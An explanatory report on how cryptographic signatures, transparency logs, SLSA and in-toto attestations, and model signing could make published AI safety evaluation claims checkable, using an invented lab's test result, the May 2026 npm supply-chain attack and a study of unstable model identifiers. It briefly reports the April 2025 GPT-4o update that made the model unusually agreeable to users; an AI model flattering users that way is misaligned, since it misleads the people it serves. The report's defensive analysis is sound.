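# Cryptographic provenance and machine-readable formats for AI evaluation claims

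## What an evaluation claim says and what a signature adds

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous behaviour, such as willingness to help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and publish the results. Government institutes and private testing firms also publish results. Each published result is an evaluation claim, meaning a statement that a named AI system got a stated result on a stated test under stated conditions. Most of the customers, regulators and researchers who act on these claims have no way to check them.

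Two kinds of tool, both largely from software security, could make evaluation claims easier to check. Cryptographic provenance is a record of where something came from and how it was made, in a form that exposes tampering. Machine-readable formats specify which facts a claim must contain and what to call them, so that a program can read and compare claims from many sources.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that AI companies had adopted ethics principles that outsiders could not hold them to. The 59 authors, from companies, universities and policy institutes, called for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true others can weigh using evidence and argument. They compared this to flying: passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the laws, institutions and technology around it, and its publicity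 about safety matters little. Four of their ten recommendations concerned institutions (such as outside audits), three software and three hardware. They did not recommend that developers sign their test results, though their recommendations on audit trails and secure hardware come close. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists developers' own reports of their evaluations among the measures that could be in place within a year, but says that such reports give "very little confidence" by themselves.

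### The parts of a claim

The invented claim "Model M complied with 12 of 500 hazardous requests" leaves out details that someone would need to repeat the test. The table compares it with a fuller version, also invented.

| Part | In the sentence | In a fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Model M" | The Model M weights of 2 March 2026, without the company's content filter |
| Test | "500 hazardous requests" | A test set named HazardSet |
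| Version | Missing | HazardSet 1.2 |
| Settings | Missing | One attempt per request, no added instructions |
| Scorer | Missing | A second model that labels each answer "complied" or "refused" |
| Result | "12 of 500" | 12 of 500, or 2.4% |
| Date | Missing | 9 March 2026 |
| Claimant | Missing | Lab L, the developer of Model M |

The missing parts can change the result substantially. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed on another try. Suppose that every request had a 2.4% chance of success on each attempt, and that attempts were independent. With ten attempts per request, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.976¹⁰, or about 21.6%, and the result would be about 108 of 500. The true figure would differ because some requests are harder than others, but a reader can learn little from "12 of 500" without knowing how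 many attempts were made per request. A stricter scorer, which counted partial answers as compliance, could also raise the number without any change in what the model wrote.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and logs

Suppose Lab L saves the fuller version as a file. A hash is a short value that a program computes from the file's exact content. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2002), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a method called SHA-256. It produces a 256-bit hash however long the file is, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so someone could replace both Lab L's file and the hash published beside it without leaving a trace.

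A digital signature closes that gap. Lab L uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, so Lab L cannot easily deny having made the claim. Cryptographers call this non-repudiation.

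Suppose a reseller of Model M changes one digit before passing the file to a customer, so that it reads "10 of 500". The customer's software computes the hash of the received file and gets a different value from the one Lab L signed, so the signature check fails. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* (1993) describes this result for any message altered in transit. The reseller cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file without Lab L's private key. The customer learns only that this is not the file Lab L signed, and cannot tell from the failed check which character changed, who changed it or what the original number was. A stray space would have caused the same failure.

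*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, currently produces unsigned reports that any party in the chain could edit. Its designers plan to add signatures over the report and hashes of the test description, the agent's revision and the model identifiers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that major cloud and AI vendors do not cryptographically sign their evaluation results either.

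The customer also needs to know that the public key belongs to Lab L, since a key is only a long number. A certificate is a statement that a given key belongs to a given name, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. If the authority mistakenly issues a certificate in Lab L's name to a stranger, the stranger can sign "0 of 500" as Lab L, and the customer's check will succeed.

Signatures also become less reliable with age, because they depend on nobody else being able to compute one that fits the key, and methods of attack improve. A safety claim may have to stand for years, and a signature under a forgeable key is weak evidence of who made the claim. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, have made it easier to forge signatures under old 1024-bit RSA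 keys, though keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. An internal Anthropic model found new ways for a future quantum computer to attack ML-DSA, a newer signature standard, but Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, described the result as no immediate danger. Chrome will nonetheless stop trusting certificate-authority keys of the common ECDSA P-256 type on 15 March 2027, according to the security newsletter *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

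A transparency log is a public list of signed entries. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can remove or change one undetected. *RFC 9162*, an internet specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes such logs for the certificates that websites use. The logs let an organisation notice a wrong certificate that names it, but they do not stop an authority from issuing one.

The mechanism is a tree of hashes. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value remains, the root:

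- entry: H(0 ‖ entry)
- pair: H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The leading 0 or 1 keeps anyone from passing off a pair as an entry. Suppose Lab L's claim is the fourth of seven entries. To prove that the claim is in the log, the operator gives the customer three values: the hash of the third entry, the combined hash of entries one and two, and the combined hash of entries five to seven. The customer hashes the claim, joins it to each value in turn, hashing the result each time, and compares the final hash with the root. For a log of a million entries, 20 values are enough. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of last month's entries, unchanged and in the same order. That proof would fail if the operator had since removed "12 of 500".

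A dishonest operator could still show one version of the log to the customer and another to everyone else, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a third party that users have to trust.

Logs of this kind already exist for software. Sigstore's *Rekor* lets software maintainers record signed information about their projects, which others can then look up. *RFC 9943*, an internet standard published in June 2026 by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the idea to signed statements about any product in a supply chain. Its design would suit Lab L's file with little change. Lab L submits the signed claim, and the log service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the entry and returns a signed receipt. A customer can check the receipt later without contacting the service. If Lab L then registers a new claim of "10 of 500", the old one stays in the log,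 and anyone with access can ask what happened between the two.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

Engineers use "attestation" with two meanings, and both come up in discussions of AI testing. Birkholz and colleagues define both in their supply-chain standard and advise writers to specify which they mean.

A software attestation is a signed, structured statement about an artifact, such as a file of model weights, and identifies the artifact by its hash. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing how developers build software, contrasts this with signing the file directly. If Lab L signs only the weights, the signature might mean "we made this" or "we consider this safe", and signer and reader have to agree on what it means. In an attestation, Lab L states the claim explicitly, for example "these weights complied with 12 of 500 requests", and the signature establishes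 only who wrote it.

A hardware attestation is a report on what software a machine has loaded, signed with a key held in a chip. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes how a device can build this report in layers. Code fixed in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, and that program measures the operating system before starting it. Whoever checks the report compares the measurements with those the expected software should give.

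For the invented claim, a software attestation would contain Lab L's own statement of the result. A hardware attestation could show that a particular machine had loaded a particular test program, which the reader would otherwise have to trust Lab L about. Some designs run the test inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer that the computer's operator cannot read.

### A signed claim and a true one

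If the digit is altered before signing, the checks do not detect it. An employee of Lab L might see the result, 12, type 10 into the file, and then sign it. The hash would match, the signature would verify, the certificate would be valid and the log would issue its receipt, even though the claim is false.

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for common machine-readable records of AI risk, separate integrity from truthfulness. Signed hashes guarantee that nobody has altered the reported values since the signing, but not that the developer tested the model on a fair and unmanipulated set of requests. Logs have a similar limit. According to the supply-chain standard by Birkholz and colleagues, registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", and issuers can make false statements by accident or on purpose.

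The signature still has some value here because it ties Lab L to its number. If a university later repeats the test on the same weights and finds 60 of 500, Lab L cannot claim that someone else altered its figure. Birkholz and colleagues base their case for logs on this kind of accountability, and expect issuers with a reputation to lose to review their statements before signing. That expectation is reasonable when someone can repeat the test, but weak otherwise. Wasi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to re-run evaluations on the same test data, identified by hash. The auditors would need access to the model and the data, which a signature does not provide.

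### Five questions for a verifier

Anyone who checks a claim without having made it is a verifier in the sense used here. A verifier of "12 of 500" has five questions to answer:

1. Who made the claim, and has anyone altered it since?
2. Which system is the claim about?
3. Did the claimant run the stated test as stated?
4. What did the claimant leave out?
5. Does the test measure the property claimed?

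A valid signature from Lab L, backed by a certificate, shows where the claim came from and whether it has been altered, but leaves the other four questions open.

Lab L can release new weights in June under the same name, "Model M". A customer who reads the signed claim in September cannot tell from the signature whether they are using the model that Lab L tested in March. A hash of the weights inside the signed file would help a customer who has the weights, but most customers of commercial models send their requests to the developer's service and never receive the weights.

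The file may list "one attempt per request" in its settings when the staff retried some requests, or the staff may have skipped the run and made up the number. Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs are two attempts to produce evidence of how the staff ran the test that does not depend on the claimant's word. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that someone did a computation correctly, and it keeps the computation's secret inputs hidden.

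Omission is harder to detect because nothing in the file is false. Lab L could run HazardSet five times, get 12, 17, 19, 21 and 23, and sign only the 12. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers may register only some of their statements, and they warn readers not to accept a signed statement without a receipt from a log they trust. Readers who follow that advice can catch a claim that Lab L shows to one customer and keeps out of the log, but they cannot detect the four results that Lab L never signed.

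Even a complete and accurate record may describe a test that measures the wrong thing. The 500 requests in HazardSet might all be blunt questions in English, of a kind that Model M has learned to refuse, while a user who splits the same question into harmless-looking steps gets an answer every time. Lab L could then sign a truthful "0 of 500" even though the model gives dangerous help to users who ask in steps.

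## What SLSA and in-toto record about how software was made

Like Lab L's customers, people who buy software have long received a finished product without being able to see how the supplier made it. A build turns the source code programmers write into the package customers install. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders took over the system that SolarWinds used to build its software and inserted malicious code during every build, so a reviewer who read only the source code would have found nothing wrong.

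SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) cites SolarWinds as one reason for its guidelines. It aims to let a customer assume that checks made on the source code still apply to the installed package. Someone verifying an evaluation claim wants similar assurance that a result obtained on one model applies to the model in use.

### An in-toto attestation, field by field

in-toto is an open-source framework for verifiable claims about any aspect of how people produce software. SLSA recommends its format and adds rules about what the claims must contain. An attestation has an outer envelope, which holds the signature, and an inner statement, which holds the claim.

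Suppose Lab L publishes the program that sends the HazardSet requests to a model and counts the answers. An attestation about how Lab L built that program would have these fields:

| Layer | Field | Purpose | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | payloadType | How to read the contents | "in-toto statement" |
| Envelope | payload | The statement | The five rows below |
| Envelope | signatures | Who vouches for the statement | Signature of build service B |
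| Statement | _type | Version of the statement format | Statement, version 1 |
| Statement | subject: name | Optional label | hazard-runner.tar.gz |
| Statement | subject: digest | Hash of the file | SHA-256, 5f3a… |
| Statement | predicateType | Kind of claim | SLSA build provenance, version 1 |
| Statement | predicate | The claim | Service B built this file from revision 9c1e of Lab L's source code |

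The signature covers more than the statement. Sigstore's *package dsse* gives the exact text that the signer signs:

- "DSSEv1" + length of type + type + length of payload + payload

A single space separates the parts. Because the signature covers the type, nobody can take text that Lab L signed as one kind of document and pass it off as another.

The subject ties the claim to a file. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches subjects purely by hash, so the attestation still applies to hazard-runner.tar.gz if a customer renames it, but not to a different file put under the old name. One subject can have several hashes, computed by different methods, and a match on any of them is enough. The producer and the verifier therefore have to agree on which methods they accept. If they accepted an old method that attackers had broken, an attacker could build a different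 file that matched on that hash alone.

The predicate can contain almost anything, and the verifier's software uses the predicate type to determine how to read it. in-toto's maintainers vet types for common uses, including one for test results, and accept proposals for new ones. SLSA's type for builds records the platform that ran the build, the kind of build, the inputs the developer chose (usually a particular revision of the source code) and, as far as possible, the other software that went into it.

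SLSA advises anyone verifying such a record to check its signature, confirm that the hash matches the file, confirm that the build platform is on their list of trusted platforms, and compare the source repository and other inputs with the values expected for that package. The check should fail if the verifier does not recognise an input. Without expected values, a verifier could accept a genuine attestation for a program built from a stranger's altered copy of Lab L's code. The expected values can come from the producer or the source repository. Some verifiers accept the first version they see and investigate any later change.

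### Signing with a key that lasts minutes

A developer who signs with one private key for years has to keep it from thieves, avoid losing it, and persuade users to accept a new key if either happens. Sigstore, a free public service with contributors including Google, Red Hat and GitHub, lets developers sign with an identity instead. It works in five steps:

1. The signer's software generates a new key pair in memory.
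2. It gets an identity token, which is a signed statement from a provider such as Google or GitHub that the signer controls a certain account. For an automated build, the token identifies the workflow, meaning the script that the build service is running.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with proof that it holds the matching private key.
4. Fulcio checks the provider's signature on the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the identity. As Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* explains, Fulcio also enters the certificate in a public log.
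5. The software signs the file and discards the private key. Rekor, Sigstore's separate log of signatures, stores the file's hash, the signature and the certificate.

The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. A verifier who checks the file a year later uses the signed time in Rekor to confirm that the signature was made within those ten minutes. The verifier also checks the signature, the chain from the certificate to Sigstore's root key, and whether the certificate contains the expected identity.

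The verifier now has to trust the identity provider, Sigstore, and Lab L's ability to protect its account. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity. Anyone who obtains Lab L's token can therefore sign as Lab L until the token expires.

Sigstore relies on its certificate log to expose such misuse, and verifiers' software must reject any certificate missing from it. But Fulcio does not monitor the log for Lab L, and the Sigstore project acknowledges that misbehaviour by its own services might go unnoticed if no outsider monitors the logs.

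### The SLSA levels and whom they ask a verifier to trust

A signed build record can still be wrong if the person running the build can change what goes into the record. SLSA's Build Track sorts builds into levels by how hard that is. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source Track, which covers how code entered the repository (SLSA, 2025). The table sets out both tracks. Its last column lists whom a verifier trusts. The entries for Build Levels 2 and 3 come from SLSA's own explanation, and the others follow from the definitions.

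| Level | What it requires | The verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the producer built the package, possibly unsigned | The producer and everyone who handles the record |
| Build 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | The platform, and every developer who can influence the build |
| Build 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and from its signing key | The platform and the people who run it |
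| Source 1 | The producer keeps its code in a version control system | The system that hosts the code, and everyone who can change the code or its history |
| Source 2 | The host preserves the history and records who made each change | The host, and everyone who can change the code, though changes are now traceable |
| Source 3 | The host continuously enforces the producer's own rules | The host, and the producer's choice of rules |
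| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | The host, and at least one of the two people |

According to SLSA, a Build Level 1 record is trivial to forge. At Level 2, the platform must have some control that keeps developers from tampering with the record, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for that control. Level 2 is meant to deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

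Under Level 3's stricter rules, a build must not be able to access the platform's signing key, influence another build running at the same time, or leave anything behind that affects a later one. The rules also prohibit cache poisoning, in which a build inserts false entries into a cache that another build uses. A cache stores intermediate files so that builds don't have to repeat work.

Level 3 does not protect against a malicious insider at the platform, so each verifier decides which platforms to trust and up to what level. In one of SLSA's examples, a platform claims Level 3 but the verifier trusts it only to Level 2. The levels also apply only to a single build, so a Level 3 package can contain components with no build record.

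In SLSA's *Source* Track, the producer alone decides what process its code changes must follow. Level 3 is evidence that the producer followed its process, but not that the process is good. Even at Level 4, a producer may permanently exempt an automated tool from review. The track could apply directly to a test set that its owner keeps in a repository. A verifier could then see who changed the requests between HazardSet 1.1 and 1.2, and whether a second person approved the changes.

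Few customers have time to check every record for every component, but a Verification Summary Attestation lets someone else do it. SLSA defines it as a signed statement that a named verifier checked an artifact against a named policy. The statement gives the time, the result and the levels the artifact reached. It can also list, by hash, the attestations the verifier examined. A customer who accepts the summary does not need to see those attestations, so the producer can keep its build process confidential.

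The customer then has to trust the verifier's competence and honesty. Under SLSA, customers should accept only particular pairings of signing key and verifier, so that one organisation cannot sign a verdict in another's name. An outside evaluator could use the same arrangement for an AI system by examining Lab L's confidential test logs and publishing only its conclusion.

### The npm attack of May 2026

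On 11 May 2026, attackers took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, according to the OSV advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). The packages belonged to TanStack, a project that makes tools for web developers. VentureBeat reported that one of them had 12.7 million downloads a week.

The malicious code stole passwords and keys from the machines of people who installed it, then used them to infect other packages those people maintained. Researchers named it Mini Shai-Hulud. Within 48 hours it had reached 172 packages, according to a count by the security company Mend that VentureBeat cited. It also affected the software company Grafana Labs, whose *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the incident had stayed within the company's GitHub environment and that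 nobody had gained unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

The attackers did not need permission to change TanStack's code, because one of the project's automated checks ran code from outside contributors with the project's own privileges. They used that check to poison a cache shared with TanStack's official release process. When the release process next ran, it loaded the attackers' files, and their code took the identity token from the machine's memory. With the token, the attackers could publish as TanStack and obtain signatures through Sigstore.

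Every malicious package therefore had a cryptographically valid attestation that identified the correct build platform, repository and workflow. SLSA described these attestations as indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages. The attackers had taken over a legitimate signer without breaking any cryptography, so a customer who ran every check in the Sigstore list above would have accepted the packages.

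VentureBeat reported that all 84 malicious versions had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, but that a scanner made by the security company Socket flagged every one within six minutes. It concluded that organisations need provenance but should not rely on it alone. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at Endor Labs, told VentureBeat that the attack got past both provenance and npm's system for authorising publishers.

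The SLSA project replied that the attestations were valid but the platform behind them met only Level 2. npm's built-in provenance requires a hosted platform and an authenticated record, but not isolation. The attack broke three Level 3 rules: one run poisoned another's cache, the build exposed the identity used for signing, and the attackers' code persisted from one run to the next. The project argued that a platform that met Level 3 would have blocked the cache poisoning.

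SLSA has the stronger case about the label. A level describes a build platform, and a verifier determines it by looking up the platform, so a valid signature cannot establish Level 3. SLSA version 1.2 already included the rule against cache poisoning six months before the attack. GitHub, whose machines ran the builds, had also stated in its documentation that its own attestations give only Level 2 by themselves, as had the software engineering blog Engineer in Tokyo. GitHub's attestations are a separate product from npm's, but the same point about isolation applies. Developers on GitHub can reach Level 3 by running their builds through a shared workflow that someone else wrote, though SLSA notes that the verifier then has to trust whoever controls that workflow.

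However, SLSA is defending its own standard, and its argument is hypothetical. Level 3 would have closed this route, but the attackers might have found another. VentureBeat's practical point also still holds despite the correction. It reported that many teams treat a valid provenance badge as proof that a package is safe. Such a team would have installed the malicious packages whatever level it believed the badge represented.

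Kennedy suggested a simpler fix, letting only one specified workflow on one specified branch publish packages. VentureBeat's own analysis found that this would not have stopped the attack by itself, because the malicious code was already running inside the approved workflow. The SLSA project also acknowledges that a check for the expected builder would have passed.

The SLSA project also acknowledges broader limits. Once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, the resulting record is accurate but the package is still compromised, and no rule that a customer applies to the attestation can fix that. The Build levels do not assess whether a project has configured its automation safely, and this attack began with an unsafe configuration. They also do not show whether the source code is malicious or contains known vulnerabilities. Two-person review under the Source Track would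 probably not have helped either, since the attackers' code never entered the branch that such a review protects.

Both runs that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's own tests detected a problem, yet the packages still appeared on npm. This was the clearest warning sign, and it was outside the attestations. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. The usual provenance verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded.

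### From software builds to evaluations

Many of these tools and formats would work for evaluation claims with little change. Lab L could put "12 of 500" in the predicate of an in-toto statement, use the hash of Model M's weights as the subject, and sign the statement through Sigstore. Some developers already sign their model weights. The program that runs the test is ordinary software, so the Build levels apply to it without change.

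The levels also suggest how to separate the people who run a test from the key that signs the result. In the weakest arrangement, Lab L's staff write the record themselves. In a stronger one, a hosted testing service runs the test and signs the record. In the strongest, the staff who set up the test can't access the signing key or affect a run through files left over from an earlier run.

Even the strongest arrangement does not show that the developer's script did what it was supposed to do, and this gap matters more for evaluations than for software. SLSA lets the developer's own build steps supply the hash of the output, and Level 3 ensures only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". In an evaluation, the output is the score. A testing service could accurately certify that Lab L's script ran and produced a file containing "10 of 500", even if the script just wrote that line without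 querying a model. To rule this out, a verifier would have to read the script or check that its hash matches a script someone trustworthy has read.

As in the npm attack, an intruder who took over Lab L's release process could publish a false safety result in Lab L's name, with a valid signature, certificate and log entry. Lab L would have to watch the logs to notice. This possibility also weakens non-repudiation, because a developer embarrassed by an old claim could say that an intruder had signed it, and the signature alone could not show whether that was true.

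As a further safeguard, someone else can often repeat a software build. Independent rebuilders take the same source code, build it on their own machines and publish the result. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give an identical file, anyone can compare the two outputs. A rebuilder with a clean cache would have produced TanStack packages that differed from the poisoned ones, and customers who downloaded from the rebuilder would have avoided the malicious code. However, according to SLSA, rebuilding does not reveal malicious code that is already in the source, and rebuilders who all run the same vulnerable software can all be compromised by the same attack.

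A verifier can rarely do the equivalent for a frontier AI model. Retraining one would take the developer's data and code, and computing power that few organisations have. Closed-source software has a milder version of this problem. According to SLSA, the software's owner must either give several outside rebuilders access to the source code, which is "unacceptable in many cases", or set up several independent rebuilders in-house, which would probably cost too much.

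Repeating the test is cheaper than repeating the training, but developers often keep the model and the test questions private. The comparison is also much less sharp than a comparison of two files. Suppose that Model M complies with each of the 500 requests with a probability of 2.4%, independently of the others. The number of requests it complies with then varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of

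- √(500 × 0.024 × 0.976) ≈ 3.4

About 95% of honest repeats would fall between 5 and 19. A repeat that gave 60 would discredit Lab L's claim, but no single repeat could show whether an employee had changed the 12 to a 10. With a reproducible build, by contrast, one altered character is enough to make the files differ.

The two fields also differ in whom they treat as the likely attacker. SLSA's advice to verifiers on what to expect in a build record assumes an adversary who can start a build and publish a package but cannot change the source code and has no inside access. SLSA states that it offers no solution for malicious producers of closed-source software. The developer that publishes an evaluation claim often has the strongest motive to improve the number. If Lab L owns the testing platform and employs the people who run it, a Level 3 record can protect customers from an intruder or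 a single dishonest employee but gives them little protection from Lab L.

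## Which system a claim is about

A customer who accepts Lab L's signature on "12 of 500" still has to find out whether the model they use is the one Lab L tested. This is easiest when they can download the model, because they can then hash its files. Customers reach a hosted model only through its provider's service, so they have only its name and its answers.

### Signing a model that users can download

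A downloadable model is usually a folder. The weights may fill several files, and other files hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens (the words and word fragments that the model reads). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for signing the whole folder at once. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and works as follows:

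1. The signer's software hashes every file in the folder.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, written as an in-toto statement.
3. It signs the manifest once and saves the result as a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. A user's software checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the manifest.

The signer can use a bare key, a company certificate or one of Sigstore's short-lived certificates. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, Sigstore's announcement of version 1.0 of the signing software, recommends the short-lived certificates, partly because the public log would expose an insider who released a model in the company's name.

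*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives the most detailed advice on using such signatures. It explains that software can also reduce the manifest to a single hash for the whole model. Lab L could use that hash as the subject of its attestation, and a customer could then confirm that the "12 of 500" claim is about the files on their own disk. The hash would not cover how the customer runs those files, for example whether they add instructions or a content filter.

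CoSAI distinguishes between claims that a model has a certain hash, claims about how its producer made it, and claims that it has a certain property. Its example of a property is a benchmark score, so its scheme can include evaluation claims. CoSAI puts such structured claims at the highest of three maturity levels, above simple signing and chains of signatures that link a model to the models and data it came from. The OpenSSF format had not reached that level when it came out, since Maruseac and colleagues listed custom fields as future work.

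CoSAI recommends that producers sign a model as soon as they have made it, because an insider could tamper with it between training and publication. It also recommends that users verify the model just before loading it. Google (2025) adds that signing during training protects users only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Developers often test a model between training and release. If Lab L recorded the model's hash at the time of the test, a customer could check whether the released files were the ones tested.

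CoSAI overstates what a valid signature proves. It states that consumers who trust the signer "can believe the information contained in the attestation". That is reasonable for a hash, which anyone can recompute, but not for a benchmark score. CoSAI acknowledges in the same guidance that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

### How many models have signatures

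NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. The AI company Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it had signed all of its Command models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, that signs each model automatically when its author uploads it.

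Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and there seems to be no current figure for how many are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on the site before the OpenSSF format existed. In June 2026 Hugging Face began letting developers publish from automated workflows without a stored password (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). That change affects who can upload a model and is separate from signing the files.

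Automatic signing would raise the numbers quickly, but it would have the weakness that the npm attack exposed. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a registry signs whatever it receives, a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

### When users run a different file

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised copies, which store each weight in fewer bits (often about 4 instead of 16) to fit on smaller machines. Third parties usually make these copies. A quantised copy of Lab L's model has a different hash from the one Lab L signed, so Lab L's attestation does not cover the copy.

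The third party could sign the copy, but as Liu and Tsai (2026) argue in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, that would show only who made it. To link the copy to the original, a verifier has to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Liu and Tsai write the conversion as

- Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantised file and W the full-precision weights. The recipe θ sets the precision of each part of the model, C is calibration data that shows which weights matter most, and M covers the tokenizer and other components. E is the computing environment, including the compiler and the type of processor.

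In August 2026 Liu and Tsai could assess 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded all the information needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for the environment in which the conversion was run. For 148 of them, the weights and calibration data were obtainable, and only the record of the software version and environment was missing.

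The environment matters because processors round differently. Some compute a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. This tiny difference can change the scale that the software picks for a block of weights, and therefore the stored values. Turning off the one-step method with a compiler setting produced identical files on the two platforms that Liu and Tsai compared. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

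Liu and Tsai also tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that published their inputs. The published information was not enough to reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. After they supplied the exact recipe and the rounding setting, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five on the other. Better records could therefore make most recent conversions checkable at little expense.

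A successful match shows that someone converted Model M honestly, but a verifier would still have to run HazardSet on the 4-bit copy to learn whether it also complies with 12 of 500 requests. Liu and Tsai also exclude attacks in which the publisher has prepared the original weights so that an honest conversion produces a harmful model. Neither testing the original nor repeating the conversion would reveal such an attack.

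### What a hosted model's name refers to

Customers of a hosted model cannot hash the system they are using. The name "Model M" refers to a service that combines weights with hidden instructions, document search, misuse filters, sampling settings, software and hardware. The provider can change any of these without changing the name, and can route customers in different countries or on different price plans to different versions.

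Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give this problem a formal definition. It has three parts:

- A resolution is a mapping r from identifiers to system configurations. For an identifier i, r(i) is the configuration that i leads to, or ⊥ if it leads nowhere.
- A resolution is stable for i over a context C if i leads to the same configuration on every observation in C. This property is referential stability. The context can be a period of time, a country, a group of users or a combination.
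- A claim about the system identified by i, for use in context C, is bound if the resolution is stable for i over C and r(i) is not ⊥.

The last condition excludes names that lead nowhere every time, such as that of a retired model, which would otherwise count as stable.

In the earlier example, Lab L tests Model M in March and replaces the model's weights in June. The claim "12 of 500" is bound for use from March to May but unbound for use from March to September, although it may still be true of the March weights.

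This weakens the accountability that a signature provides. If a university gets 60 of 500 in September, Lab L can reply that the model has changed since March. The university cannot tell whether Lab L's number was wrong, the two methods differed or the system was different. An outside auditor who tests a model before release likewise cannot tell from the name whether the public later gets the same system.

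Ristea and Mavroudis describe two incidents in which this happened. In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o, the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

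In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which xAI later deployed as a fix. The GPT-4o case is a clearer example because both the change and its reversal are documented. For Grok, a stable version name would have helped only if someone had also recorded which version produced each output.

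### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

OpenAI offers dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for versions it documents as fixed. It has also returned a code called system_fingerprint with each answer, described as identifying the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis considered this code the most detailed identifier any provider supplied, and tested whether it was stable.

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 requests from one US account, with the same settings, including a fixed random seed, so only the time varied on their side. A perfectly stable model name would have returned the same fingerprint every time.

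| Requested name, from fewest fingerprints to most | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Ristea and Mavroudis concluded that no name, including the four dated ones, was stable enough to support an evaluation claim. Still, the fingerprints seem to depend partly on which version answered and partly on something that changes far more often. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with its August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the general name pointed to that version. The May and November 2024 versions shared none with any other name.

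OpenAI has not published the field's precise meaning, so nobody outside the company knows what that something is. A new fingerprint could indicate new weights or just a different group of servers. By Ristea and Mavroudis's own definition, a name is unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. The study cannot establish that, because it counted fingerprints and did not measure whether the model's behaviour changed along with them. The result shows that outsiders cannot use the field to confirm that a dated model has stayed the same, but it does not show that the model changed.

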